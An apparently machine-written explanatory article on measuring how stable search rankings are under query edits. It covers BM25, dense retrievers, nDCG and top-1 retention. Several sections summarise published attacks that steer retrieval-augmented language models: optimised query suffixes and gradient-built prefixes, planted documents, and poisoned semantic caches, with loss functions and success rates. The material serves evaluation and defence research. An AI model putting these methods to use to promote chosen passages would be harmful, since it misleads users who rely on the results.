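# Measuring how stable top-k search results are under adversarial query edits

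## Ranked results, query edits and a worked example

A search engine scores documents against a query and returns them in descending order of score. The results are stable if this list changes little when somebody alters the query's wording or spelling but keeps its meaning. For example, people who type "cheap flights to Lisbon", "low-cost flights to Lisbon" and "cheap flights to Lisbn" all want the same pages. Stability is different from what information retrieval researchers usually measure, which is whether the documents that answer the query are near the top of the list. The original query is called the clean query, and the altered version is called the edited query. Many edits are accidental, but an adversarial query edit is one that somebody has searched for, or picked out of many, because it damages the results.

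### How a query becomes a ranking

The older way to score a document is to look for the query's words in it. The standard formula for this kind of keyword search is BM25, short for "Best Match 25". As Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set it out, a document's score is a sum over the query words that the document contains:

score = Σ idf × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl))

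idf = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, dl is the document's length, avdl is the average document length in the collection, N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. The setting k₁ controls how quickly each repetition of the word adds less to the score, and b controls how heavily the formula penalises long documents. (k₁ is unrelated to the k in "top k".) Some versions, such as the one in *Latent Terms* (2026), multiply the fraction by k₁ + 1, which scales every score equally and so doesn't change the ranking.

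The idf factor gives rare words more weight. Suppose "Lisbon" occurs in 1,000 of a million documents and "cheap" in 100,000. With natural logarithms, the idf of "Lisbon" is about 6.9 and that of "cheap" about 2.2. The other factor grows as a word is repeated but never reaches 1. With k₁ at 0.9, one occurrence in a document of average length gives 0.53, two give 0.69 and ten give 0.92. Velev (2026) kept this default value of k₁ when comparing 33 retrievers in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*.

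If a typist drops a letter from "Lisbon" and the system has no spelling correction, the misspelt word matches almost nothing. The large contribution from "Lisbon" disappears from the scores, and the system ranks documents for cheap flights to anywhere. A similar typo in "cheap" does much less harm. Replacing a word with a synonym removes the old word's contribution from documents that contain it and adds the new word's contribution to documents that contain the new one.

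Dense retrievers try to compare meanings, so a document can rank high without sharing any words with the query. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a neural language model turns the query and each document into vectors, typically of 768 numbers. The score is the dot product or the cosine of the two vectors. The system computes the document vectors in advance, so at query time it only encodes the query and finds the nearest documents, generally with an approximate search algorithm that is faster but slightly less precise than an exact search.

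The drawback of dense retrieval is that nobody can trace an edit's effect word by word. As Velev points out, a dense score is not a sum of separate contributions from each term. Changing one word changes the whole query vector, which can change the score of every document in the collection, including documents that contain neither the old word nor the new one.

In the common pipeline that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a fast retriever picks a small set of candidates from millions of documents, and a slower model that reads the query and document together then reorders them. A query edit can damage the results at either stage, but the second stage cannot recover a document that the first one misses.

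### Why the first k results matter

The top-k results are the k documents with the highest scores, and they are usually the only ones people see. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) cites eye-tracking and click studies in which the first result took most of the attention and few users went beyond the six or seven items that fit on a desktop screen. The AI summaries that Google places above many results seem to have reduced clicking further. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which covers the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, so differences between the searches may explain part of that gap.

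A language model that reads search results has a stricter cut-off than a person does, because the software around it passes on a fixed number of documents and the model cannot scroll. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 830 hard research questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. The models could search repeatedly, but each search returned five results, each cut to its first 512 tokens (word pieces). GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly when the search tool was BM25 and 70.1% when it was a dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The weaker GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% correctly with BM25 and 35.4% with the dense retriever. GPT-4.1 reached 93.5% when it was given every document that held relevant evidence, so most of its failures came from the search results it received.

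Returning more results does not guarantee more accurate answers, because a reader may not use the documents it is given. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, ran two open-weight models on 100 questions from the same benchmark, after planting a wrong answer in the conversation, and compared five results per search with twenty. The longer lists raised the share of answer-bearing documents that the models retrieved by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0. That interval does not rule out a useful gain, but a separate experiment in the same paper gives reason to doubt one. Even when an answer-bearing page ranked first, the models often never opened it, since the results list showed only a title and a short preview.

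### Relevance labels and accuracy scores

Measuring the quality of a ranked list requires relevance labels, which are judgements, usually made by people, that a document answers a query. Robertson and Zaragoza tie relevance to the information need behind the query, and the query is only one, possibly poor, expression of that need. Researchers can therefore reuse labels on an edited query if the edit preserves the need. If "low-cost flights to Lisbon" expresses the same need as "cheap flights to Lisbon", a page that is relevant to one is relevant to the other. If an edit changes the need, the old labels no longer apply, and a lower score may mean only that the system returned results that suit the new need.

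Three accuracy scores turn labels into numbers for a single query, and researchers then average them over a test set:

- **Recall at k** = (relevant documents in the top k) / (all relevant documents for the query)
- **Precision at 1** = 1 if the first result is relevant, 0 if it is not
- **nDCG@10** = DCG@10 / IDCG@10, where DCG@10 = Σ (2^rel(i) − 1) / log₂(i + 1) over ranks i = 1 to 10

nDCG stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain. In the formula, rel(i) is the label of the document at rank i, and IDCG is the highest DCG that any ordering could reach for that query. Labels may be graded, for example from 0 to 3, so that a highly relevant document contributes more than a marginal one at the same rank. With yes/no labels, the numerator is 1 or 0. The logarithm reduces the weight of lower ranks, so a relevant document counts in full at rank 1, 0.631 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.289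 at rank 10. Replacing 10 with another k changes the cut-off.

Recall at k ignores the order of results within the top k, while nDCG is higher when relevant results rank nearer the top. On BEIR, a benchmark that pools datasets from many domains, Velev measured an nDCG@10 of 0.427 for BM25, a keyword search method. The best dense retriever, NV-Embed-v2, scored 0.612, and DPR, one of the earliest, scored 0.251.

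The discount could take other forms. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, introduced the measure with a slightly different discount, which divides by log₂(i) from rank 2 onwards and leaves rank 1 unchanged. They wanted a discount gentle enough to allow for users who read far down the list. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) shows that, on large collections, discounts that fall appreciably faster than 1/i lose much of their power to tell ranking methods apart. Software can also cause differences. In a comparison of libraries for recommender systems, *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022), seven libraries returned an nDCG of 0.093 and an eighth returned 0.463 because a bug left out the division by IDCG. Two nDCG figures from different programs may therefore differ even when the search results are the same.

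Labelling also takes a lot of work and never covers everything. For the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, 14 student annotators worked more than 400 hours. Evaluations usually count unjudged documents as non-relevant. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection to 9.8 million documents, the recall at 5 of Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the added documents that displaced labelled ones may have been good evidence without a label. Answer accuracy also fell in the two models they tested with that retriever, so the loss was probably not just an artefact of missing labels. Similarly, if a query edit replaces a labelled page with an equally useful unlabelled one, the score falls even though the results are just as useful.

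### The example

The example uses one query and ten documents, A to J, with yes/no relevance labels and k = 5. The relevant documents are B and D, shown in bold. The clean query returns the documents in alphabetical order. Two edited versions with the same meaning return them in other orders.

| Query | Ranks 1–5 | Ranks 6–10 | Recall@5 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A **B** C **D** E | F G H I J | 1 | 0.651 |
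| Edit 1 | **B** A **D** F G | C E H I J | 1 | 0.920 |
| Edit 2 | A C E F G | **B** **D** H I J | 0 | 0 |

The clean query and edit 1 both have B and D, the two relevant documents, in their top five, so recall at 5 is 2 out of 2 for each. Edit 2 has neither in its top five, so its recall at 5 is 0.

For nDCG@5, the ideal list puts B and D in the first two places, so IDCG is 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. In the clean list, B is at rank 2 and contributes 0.631, and D is at rank 4 and contributes 0.431, so nDCG@5 is 1.062 / 1.631 = 0.651. Edit 1 moves B to rank 1 and D to rank 3, which raises the score to (1 + 0.5) / 1.631 = 0.920. Edit 2 moves B and D to ranks 6 and 7, just below the cut-off, so the score is 0. A person who scrolls further would still find both documents, but a language model that receives only the top five would get neither. With the original discount of Järvelin and Kekäläinen, the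 three values would be 0.75, 0.815 and 0. Their order is the same, but the improvement from edit 1 is much smaller.

The example simplifies real search by using the same ten documents in all three lists. A real edit can bring in documents from anywhere in the collection and push others far down the ranking.

### Comparing lists and comparing scores

There are two ways to measure the effect of these edits. The first compares the edited list with the clean list, for instance by counting how many of the clean top five remain in the top five. This needs no relevance labels, so an engineer can run it on every query in a log with a few extra searches. However, it can't show whether the results got better or worse. Edit 1 replaces C and E with F and G in the top five, which the comparison counts as two departures, even though none of the four documents is relevant and the list improved.

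The other way is to compare accuracy scores on the clean query and the edited query. This needs labels, which have gaps. Liu and colleagues define a model as robust, up to a tolerance δ, if its average accuracy on an altered test set differs from its average on the original by at most δ. Because the definition uses the absolute difference, a rise from 0.651 to 0.920 breaches a tolerance of 0.1 just as a fall of the same size would. Because it compares averages, gains on some queries can cancel out equal losses on others. Their survey describes the core of robust retrieval as protecting the stability of the top-K results, yet a system can satisfy this definition while returning entirely different documents after an edit, as long as the replacements score as well on average.

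Stability under query edits belongs to the first, label-free approach, but evaluation researchers also use the word for how dependably a metric ranks search systems. *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches* (Türkmen, Lease and Kutlu, 2023) uses a procedure from Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees that draws about half of a test collection's queries at random, checks which of two systems scores higher on them, and repeats the draw 1,000 times. If one system scores higher in 700 of the draws, the metric has a stability of 0.7 for that pair. Only the sample of queries changes, not their wording, so the result doesn't show whether either system would return the same documents after a typo.

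## Which query edits count as adversarial

A search system's stability score depends on which edits the evaluator allows, how large they may be, and whether the evaluator picks them at random or by how much they damage the results. In the example above, an evaluator who applies one of the two edits at random will find an average recall at 5 of 0.5, while one who always keeps the more damaging edit will find 0.

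### The usual families of edits

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (Penha, Câmara and Hauff, 2021) presents a taxonomy of edits derived from queries that people had written. The queries came from the UQV100 dataset, for which crowd workers read a short description of an information need and typed the query they would use. The workers produced an average of 57.7 different queries per need. The researchers sorted 100 pairs of queries for the same need by what had changed, then labelled 550 more pairs.

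Two of their categories change what the query asks, either by making it broader or narrower ("popular food in switzerland" becomes "popular food in zurich") or by moving to another aspect of the topic. These made up 43% of the changes the researchers labelled, although both queries in each pair came from the same information need. Penha and colleagues excluded them and tested only changes of wording, and later studies have mostly done the same. The table shows the usual families of edits, plus token insertion, which comes from other work.

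| Family | Clean query | Edited query |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | what is theraderm used for | what is thrraderm used for |
| Reordering | right pelvic pain causes | causes pelvic pain right |
| Synonym replacement | when did the apple iphone se come out | when did the apple iphone se arriving out |
| Paraphrase | cures for a bald spot | cures for baldness |
| Stopword removal | where does the donkey talk in the bible | donkey talk bible |
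| Token insertion | cheap flights to Lisbon | cheap flights to Lisbon walnut |

The last example is invented. The synonym and stopword examples come from Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, who applied the first five families to eight dense retrievers. They misspelled a query by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping a character in one keyword of more than three letters. They reordered a query by swapping two words, replaced one content word with a synonym, and removed stopwords by deleting every function word ("the", "in", "does"). A paraphrase can rewrite the whole query. When a family had two methods, they chose one at random for each query, and they repeated everything with five random seeds.

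Chen, Luo and colleagues draw the boundaries differently. In *Towards Robust Dense Retrieval via Local Ranking Alignment* (2022), they also added punctuation marks and changed verb tenses. The tense change turned "what happens when stop drinking alcohol" into "what happening when stop drinking alcohol".

Besides the families of edits, an evaluator needs an edit budget, which limits how much of a query may change and how many edits the editor may try. The same budget is harsher on short queries. Changing one word alters about 17% of a six-word query but about 6% of an 18-word query, and average query length in the four datasets Li and colleagues used ranges from 6.0 to 17.6 words. They suggest that this partly explains why paraphrasing did little harm on the dataset with the longest queries. Differences in stability between datasets can therefore reflect query length as much as the retriever.

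Some edits don't apply to every query. For example, a query without stopwords cannot lose any. Chen, Luo and colleagues kept the original query in such cases, as did Penha and colleagues, who also restored it when an edit had changed the meaning. Counting these unchanged queries makes a system look more stable than it is. When Penha and colleagues replaced words using WordNet, a dictionary of synonym groups, only 16 of the 43 queries in one test set received a valid edit. Even if all 16 edits had changed the results, 63% of the queries would have shown no change. A stability score should cover only the queries that received a valid edit.

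### Random, selected and optimised edits

The weakest setting uses random edits. The editor sees only the query, not the search system, and draws a change from one of the families. Averaging over many draws estimates how stable the results are when users make ordinary mistakes.

A stronger editor tries several edits and keeps the one that damages the results most. Any user of the search system can do this by comparing each new result list with the clean one, without knowing anything about the model. An editor who measures damage by accuracy also needs relevance labels, which an outsider rarely has. Selection matters even when every candidate is an ordinary edit. When Penha and colleagues used labels to pick the best-performing version of each query, nDCG@10 rose by 0.08 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other. Picking the worst version would exploit the same variation in performance.

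The strongest editors use feedback from the system to construct an edit. Wang and Yu (2025), in *DeRAG*, looked for a few tokens that, when added to the end of a query, would lift a chosen wrong document into the top k. They scored each candidate suffix s by a loss:

L(s) = max(0, τₖ − sim(q + s, t))

Here q + s is the query with the suffix attached, t is the chosen document, sim is the retriever's similarity score and τₖ is the score of the k-th ranked document. The loss is 0 once the chosen document reaches the top k, and until then it measures how far the document's score is below τₖ.

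The search starts with a population of random suffixes. For each one, the program builds a candidate by adding a scaled difference between two other suffixes to a third, converting the result back into real tokens, and mixing it with the current suffix. The program keeps whichever of the two has the lower loss and repeats the process until the loss stops falling. The editor doesn't need access to the model's internals but does need the similarity scores, which an ordinary results page doesn't show. With at most five tokens and a few hundred model calls, Wang and Yu's method beat random suffixes. Their dense retriever was BERT-base-uncased, a general language model from 2018, so their success rates may not carry over to retrievers trained for search.

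An editor with access to the model's internals can also use its gradients, which show how the score responds to each token. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used gradients to build a harmful prefix in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*. They needed to know the passage they wanted to promote and the one they wanted to remove, but not the rest of the collection.

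Liu and colleagues call this kind of access white-box and describe a way to attack documents without it. The attacker sends many queries to the closed system, trains an imitation on the rankings it returns, and attacks the imitation, hoping the result transfers to the original. The same approach could work for query edits, but Li and colleagues point out that a poor imitation of a large retriever makes the target look safer than it is.

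Both of these optimised attacks target a particular document rather than trying to disturb the results as much as possible. An attack that brings a wrong document into the top 20 may leave the other 19 results unchanged, and the results may still be reshuffled when a system keeps that document out. Success rates for targeted attacks therefore cannot replace a stability score.

### Who edits queries in practice

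Most edits come from people who type carelessly or phrase the same need differently. Random edits are supposed to imitate these changes but may do it badly. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) covers systems that decide when to search before a language model answers. In one set-up, answer accuracy on the question set SQuAD fell from 27.6% to 17.6% after spelling errors and to 14.5% after people rewrote the questions. A set of machine-made edits can thus miss the changes that reduce accuracy most.

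The threat is more realistic when an attacker can alter someone else's query before it reaches the search system, since malicious users gain little by spoiling their own searches. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who appends text to the victim's query without knowing the question in advance, and who also plants a few documents in the collection.

Software also rewrites queries, usually to improve the results. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) compares 14 retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark of hard questions that includes versions rewritten by five language models. The rewritten queries are four to eight times as long as the originals. GPT-4's versions raised average nDCG@10 from 18.6 to 24.7 on a 100-point scale. But on mathematics-competition and programming problems, the versions from all five models lowered it by 2 to 4 points. These rewrites aren't adversarial,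 because nobody chose them to do damage. They also add reasoning to the query, so they may not preserve its meaning exactly. An engineer who runs such software would learn more from testing its rewrites than from testing random typos.

### Edits that change what the user wants

Changed results count against a system only if the edit preserves the user's need, and it isn't always clear whether an edit does. The iPhone query is a borderline case. The tool replaced one word of the phrase "come out", which means "go on sale". The result isn't English, but any reader can tell that the user wants a release date. However, hardly anyone would type it, and Penha and colleagues wanted edits that a user might plausibly produce.

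Other synonym replacements fail both tests. Penha and colleagues found that one tool turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". Checking by hand, they accepted fewer than 38% of the WordNet replacements and about 62% of those from a tool that looks for nearby words in an embedding space. Some of the rejected queries were unchanged copies, so the share whose meaning changed is smaller than the share rejected. Li and colleagues drew their synonyms from the same two methods. Without filtering, up to half of such a test set may be unchanged or invalid queries.

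Removing stopwords can change a query's meaning. Penha and colleagues used the stopword list from NLTK, a common language-processing library. The list includes "no" and "not", so removing its words turns "plants not safe for cats" into "plants safe cats". It also includes "before" and "after", which matter in a question about eating before or after a blood test. Even so, the annotators accepted 99.5% of the stopword removals on one of the two datasets, perhaps because few of its questions depended on such words.

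Deleting a word from a query can change what it asks for. *A Study on the Efficiency and Generalization of Light Hybrid Retrievers* (2022) selects six edits on the grounds that none changes the query's meaning, and one of them is random word deletion. But deleting "364" from "hp 364 ink" changes which product the user has asked for. BM25 would give much of the weight to the rare code, so its results would change, as they should. A system that ignored model numbers would return the same list for both queries and get a perfect stability score.

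Typos and swapped words can also change a query's meaning. Changing one letter turns "ileum", part of the small intestine, into "ilium", a hip bone. Swapping two words turns "flights from Lisbon to Porto" into a search for the return journey. Penha and colleagues counted all misspellings and reorderings as valid without checking them individually, so a test set built this way can contain edits that change the meaning.

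These errors matter more when an evaluator keeps only the worst of several edits. Edits that change the information need often change the results most, so choosing the worst edit tends to favor invalid ones. If each edit independently has a 62% chance of being valid, five edits will all be valid only about 9% of the time. The worst of the five may be an edit that changed the question, in which case the system may have been right to return different results.

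### How researchers check that the meaning survives

Human judgement is the most direct check. Penha and colleagues labelled 1,371 pairs themselves, recording whether each edit kept the meaning and whether it belonged to the intended family. People also make mistakes, especially outside their own field. Penha and colleagues give changing "durable medical equipment" to "sustainable medical equipment" as an example of a valid edit, but in American health insurance the original phrase is a fixed term for things like wheelchairs and hospital beds, and "sustainable" suggests something else.

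Automatic checks are cheaper but often measure fluency rather than whether an edit keeps the searcher's need. Liu and colleagues list grammar checkers and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, among the checks that researchers apply to altered documents. These two would probably flag "arriving out", which keeps the need, and pass "where is the ilium", which changes it.

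Embedding similarity comes closer to measuring meaning. A model turns the clean and edited texts into vectors, and the evaluator rejects the edit if the vectors are too far apart. *One Word is Enough* (2026), a study of attacks that change a single word in a document, reports over 97% similarity to the original text. That figure doesn't apply to queries, because one word is a tiny part of most documents but a sixth of a six-word query.

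The similarity check becomes circular when the system under test is also an embedding model. A dense retriever's results change because an edit moves the query vector, and the check discards the edits that move it furthest. If one model does both jobs and its vectors have length 1, an edit can change a document's score by at most √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine similarity between the clean and edited query vectors. This limit is 0.245 when c is 0.97 and 0.045 when c is 0.999. An evaluator can make almost any retriever look stable by raising the similarity threshold.

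Using a different embedding model for the check helps, but the two models may share blind spots. Wang and Yu cite research suggesting that separately trained embedding models arrange texts in similar ways. If both models place "with stops" close to "no stops", the edit will pass the check and the retriever will return nearly the same flights, which the evaluator will record as stability. Having people judge at least a sample of the edits avoids this problem, and the sample should include the most damaging ones.

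### Edits to documents and the two uses of "adversarial"

Much of the research on adversarial search concerns changes to documents, typically by a website owner who wants a page to rank higher or someone who plants false pages in a collection. A planted document can affect many queries, but it displaces existing documents only by ranking above them, without changing their scores. A query edit can change those scores, though only for a single search.

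Resistance to document attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to query edits. Li and colleagues planted 50 documents, each optimised against the retriever under test, in collections of millions. For the retriever Contriever, at least one planted document reached the top 20 for 94.8% of the test queries on the dataset NQ. For another retriever, GTE, no planted document reached the top 20 on either NQ or MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. Yet random synonym replacement in the MS MARCO queries reduced nDCG@10 by between 22% and 27% for every retriever they tested, including GTE.

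Liu and colleagues, in their survey, define adversarial robustness by changes to documents. They class queries with typos, reorderings and paraphrases as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike those in the training data. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) uses the same two headings. Papers on edited queries often don't use the word "adversarial". Penha and colleagues state that they did not optimise their edits to trick models. Hagen, Scells and Potthast (2024) extended that study to newer models in *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models*, using the term "query variation robustness". *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) uses "query-level robustness".

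Other researchers apply the word "adversarial" to queries. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) includes attacks on both queries and documents among its adversarial operations. As the table shows, some authors also use the word for edits that nobody chose for the damage they cause.

| Study | Change to the query | How the authors chose it | Their term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penha and colleagues | Ten methods in four families | At random or by fixed rule, then filtered for validity | Query variations |
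| Li and colleagues | Five families | At random or by fixed rule, five seeds | Natural query variations |
| *Light Hybrid Retrievers* | Six methods from a software library | Without a search for damage | Adversarial attacks |
| *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* | One or two unrelated tokens | Without a search for damage | Adversarial token insertion |
| Wang and Yu | Up to five appended tokens | Optimised against the retriever | Adversarial suffix |

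The label "adversarial" can be misleading. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, "adversarial" token insertion raised the nDCG@10 of one retriever, GTE-Qwen2, from 23.3 to 24.3. A true worst case can never score above the clean query, because an attacker could always leave the query unchanged.

No study in the table searched specifically for the most harmful natural edits. Wang and Yu searched for damaging suffixes, but these often consisted of obscure or foreign tokens that no ordinary user would type. The other four studies tested more natural changes, such as typos and synonyms, and their figures describe typical edits. The most damaging natural rewording of a query could do considerably more harm.

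## Top-1 retention

Top-1 retention is the share of query and edit pairs for which the first result stays the same. If d₁(q) is the document that the system ranks first for query q, and the test set has N pairs of a clean query qᵢ and an edited query qᵢ′, then

top-1 retention = (1/N) × Σ [d₁(qᵢ) = d₁(qᵢ′)]

The bracket is 1 if the two documents are the same and 0 otherwise. A retention of 0.9 means nine in ten edits left the first result in place.

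In the example, document A comes first for the clean query. Edit 1 puts B first, so its retention is 0. Edit 2 leaves A first, so its retention is 1. Retention is therefore higher for the edit that made the results worse. Edit 1 moved a relevant document to the top and raised nDCG@5 from 0.651 to 0.920, while edit 2 pushed both relevant documents out of the top five and kept A, which is irrelevant, in first place. An attacker looking for the lowest retention would choose edit 1 and improve the results.

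### Which pairs to count

Plain top-1 retention counts every query, whether or not the first result for the unedited query was relevant, so it needs no relevance labels. It estimates how often users will see a different top result when they reword a query.

To measure how often edits spoil a correct first result, an evaluator must count only the queries whose clean first result was relevant, which requires relevance labels. The example query would not count because A is not relevant.

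Researchers who attack image classifiers face the same choice. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "prediction change", where the altered image gets a different label from the original, from definitions that compare the new label with the true one. They note that the definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier, because its original label is almost always the true one. Search systems are much less accurate at rank 1. In *Improving Document Retrieval Coherence for Semantically Equivalent Queries*, Campese, Moschitti and Lauriola (2025) measured a precision at 1 of 22.8% for a dense retriever they had fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Counting only the queries whose first result was labelled relevant before any edit would cut their 3,490 test queries to about 800. Some of the discarded queries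 probably had a good first result that nobody had labelled.

A search query can also have several relevant documents, so the first result can change and still be correct. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) accounts for this by sorting queries into four groups: correct before and after the change, correct only before (lost), correct only after (fixed), and wrong both times. The paper studies replacing one retriever with another, but the same groups work for query edits. In the example, edit 1 fixes the result at rank 1, while the result at rank 1 is wrong both before and after edit 2.

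The main figure is the share of queries with a relevant first result that lose it after the change. When BGE-large, a dense retriever, replaced BM25 on 3,452 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, 37.5% of these queries lost their relevant first result, but the total number of queries with one rose by 708. The loss rate leaves out the queries that the change fixed, so it needs to be reported with the number of fixes.

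The targeted version counts how often an edit lifts a wrong document, chosen in advance by the attacker, to rank 1. It measures whether an attacker can decide what the user sees first. If the chosen document wasn't already first, every success also changes the first result, so top-1 retention is at most 1 minus the targeted success rate on the same pairs. Retention may be much lower, because a failed attack can still put some other document first. In the example, an attacker who wanted F in first place would fail with both edits, although edit 1 changed the first result.

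### An optimised prefix and its success rates

Hu and colleagues measured the targeted version in 2024. They added a short optimised prefix to a question, aiming to bring a chosen wrong passage to the top of the results and push the right one off the list. They attacked three general language models whose internal states can serve as vectors (GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B) and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, one of the better embedding models of the time. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the rates below describe systems of that period.

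Hu and colleagues built their test data from the first 1,000 entries in each of four collections: actors from the film database IMDB, basketball players, books and Nobel prize winners. They turned every entry into a passage and a question with a fixed template, so the searches ran over small collections of passages that looked very similar.

Before attacking, they checked how often each model placed the right entry in the top 10. GPT-J did so for only 51.5% of the IMDB questions. For each model, they then attacked only the questions whose right entry was in the top 10. The table gives their figures for two of the models. The last column is the product of the first two percentages.

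| Collection | Model | Right entry in clean top 10 | Target reaches rank 1 | Target reaches top 10 | Target at rank 1, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | GPT-J | 51.5% | 68.4% | 88.6% | 35.2% |
| IMDB | SFR | 100% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Basketball | GPT-J | 76.1% | 31.3% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Basketball | SFR | 100% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| Books | GPT-J | 81.7% | 43.3% | 63.8% | 35.4% |
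| Books | SFR | 96.9% | 18.7% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| Nobel | GPT-J | 72.8% | 60.2% | 77.9% | 43.8% |
| Nobel | SFR | 100% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |

The exclusion makes a large difference. The 68.4% for GPT-J on IMDB applies to only about 515 of the 1,000 questions, so the attack is known to have worked on about 352. GPT-J looks three times as easy to attack on IMDB as SFR by the published rates, but only about 1.6 times as easy when successes are counted as a share of all questions. On the basketball data, the same change reverses the order of the two models.

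Both calculations are legitimate. The published rate measures how often the attack beats a system that had found the right entry. The last column measures the share of all users who would have had a usable result list and then seen the attacker's passage first. It doesn't measure what the prefix would have done to the excluded questions. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) avoids that gap for image classifiers by computing targeted success over all inputs and restricting only untargeted success to inputs that the classifier had right. That seems the better rule for search too, since an attacker can promote a chosen page whether or not the original results were good.

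Excluding questions by the top 10 also doesn't guarantee that the clean first result was correct. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a question about Fred Astaire's professions, Mistral-7B returned the entry for another actor, Randolph Scott, before the attack and the entry for J. T. Walsh after it. The attack succeeded, but both results were wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such experiments, recommends reporting accuracy without an attack alongside the attack results. Hu and colleagues do this for the top 10 but not for rank 1, so readers can't work out from their figures how many correct first results the prefix displaced.

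The published rates give only an upper limit on top-1 retention. On IMDB, this limit is 31.6% for GPT-J and 77.5% for SFR, among the questions that remained after the exclusion. True retention could be much lower, because the published rates don't count cases where the prefix put a third passage on top.

The comparison between the two models is also unfair because GPT-J received a five-token prefix and SFR a ten-token one. The extra tokens should have helped the attacker, so the difference in prefix length probably doesn't explain SFR's lower rates on IMDB and books. A low success rate may also mean only that the attack was weak. When Hu and colleagues varied one setting of their method against Mistral-7B on IMDB, its rank-1 success ranged from 16.6% to 40.1%. Two attacks that they adapted from other work reached 2.0% and 0.8% against the same model.

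Some of the prefixes arguably change what the query is about. In one printed example, the prefix contains the name of the Nobel laureate whose entry it promotes. The edited query then mentions two people, so returning the promoted laureate's entry is not an obvious mistake.

### A rerun with random text as a control

In 2025, Wang and Yu reran this method on four datasets, with about 100 queries and 1,000 documents for each, and compared it with their own method and a control of five random tokens. The BERT model they attacked was not new. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the 2024 method moved the target to rank 1 for 14.6% of queries, the best variant of their own method did so for 19.8%, and random tokens never did. On MS MARCO, the rates were 83%, 66% and 34%, respectively.

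Five random tokens, with no optimisation, put the chosen wrong document first for 34% of the queries, which is the most useful number here. Wang and Yu suggest that their MS MARCO sample was easy to disturb because it was small and repetitive. Whatever the reason, an 83% success rate is less impressive when random tokens already achieve 34%. Hu and colleagues compared their prefix with other attacks, not with random text, so their rates lack this baseline.

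Small differences in these results mean little. With 100 queries and a true rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, more than the gap between the two methods on SciFact. The table also shows signs of noise. On MS MARCO, random tokens brought the target into the top 10 for 76% of queries but into the top 20 for only 71%, which is impossible if both figures come from the same result lists.

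Most studies of query edits on current dense retrievers do not report top-1 retention. Li and colleagues, for example, report drops in nDCG@10 but not how often the first result changed.

### Where a first-result measure works

Top-1 retention can be computed without relevance labels and is easy to explain to people unfamiliar with nDCG. It also bounds the change in precision at 1, because an edit that keeps the same first result cannot change whether that result is relevant.

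Top-1 retention fits best where a system acts on one result, as a semantic cache does. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes how these caches store earlier questions with the answers that a language model gave. When a new question arrives, the cache compares its vector with the stored ones, and if the similarity passes a threshold, it returns the stored answer without calling the model. Only rank 1 matters because nobody sees the second-best match. An evaluator needs to treat "no match" as a possible first result, because rewording a question may lower its similarity below the threshold.

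High retention can be a drawback even here. The same paper studies attackers who plant a harmful answer in the cache under a question very similar to one that other people will ask. The attack works only if later rewordings still retrieve the planted entry, so a cache with perfect top-1 retention would return the harmful answer for every rewording.

Most search systems show or pass on more than one result, so a measure of only the first result misses damage further down. Wang and Yu tested this on 500 questions from SQuAD, giving a language model the top 10 passages. For 42% of the questions, their suffix lifted an unrelated passage into ranks 2 to 10 but not to rank 1, which a targeted rank-1 rate counts as a failed attack. The model gave exactly correct answers to 16.2% of these questions, compared with 32.2% of the full set before the attack. These percentages cover different sets of questions,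 but the model scored 34.8% on the questions where the attack failed completely, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the drop.

### Near-duplicates, ties and narrow misses

Top-1 retention can also fall when nothing important has changed. Suppose a news agency's story appears on two websites, and a query edit swaps the copies in first and second place. The user reads the same text, but retention is 0. An evaluator can group duplicates and count a swap within a group as no change.

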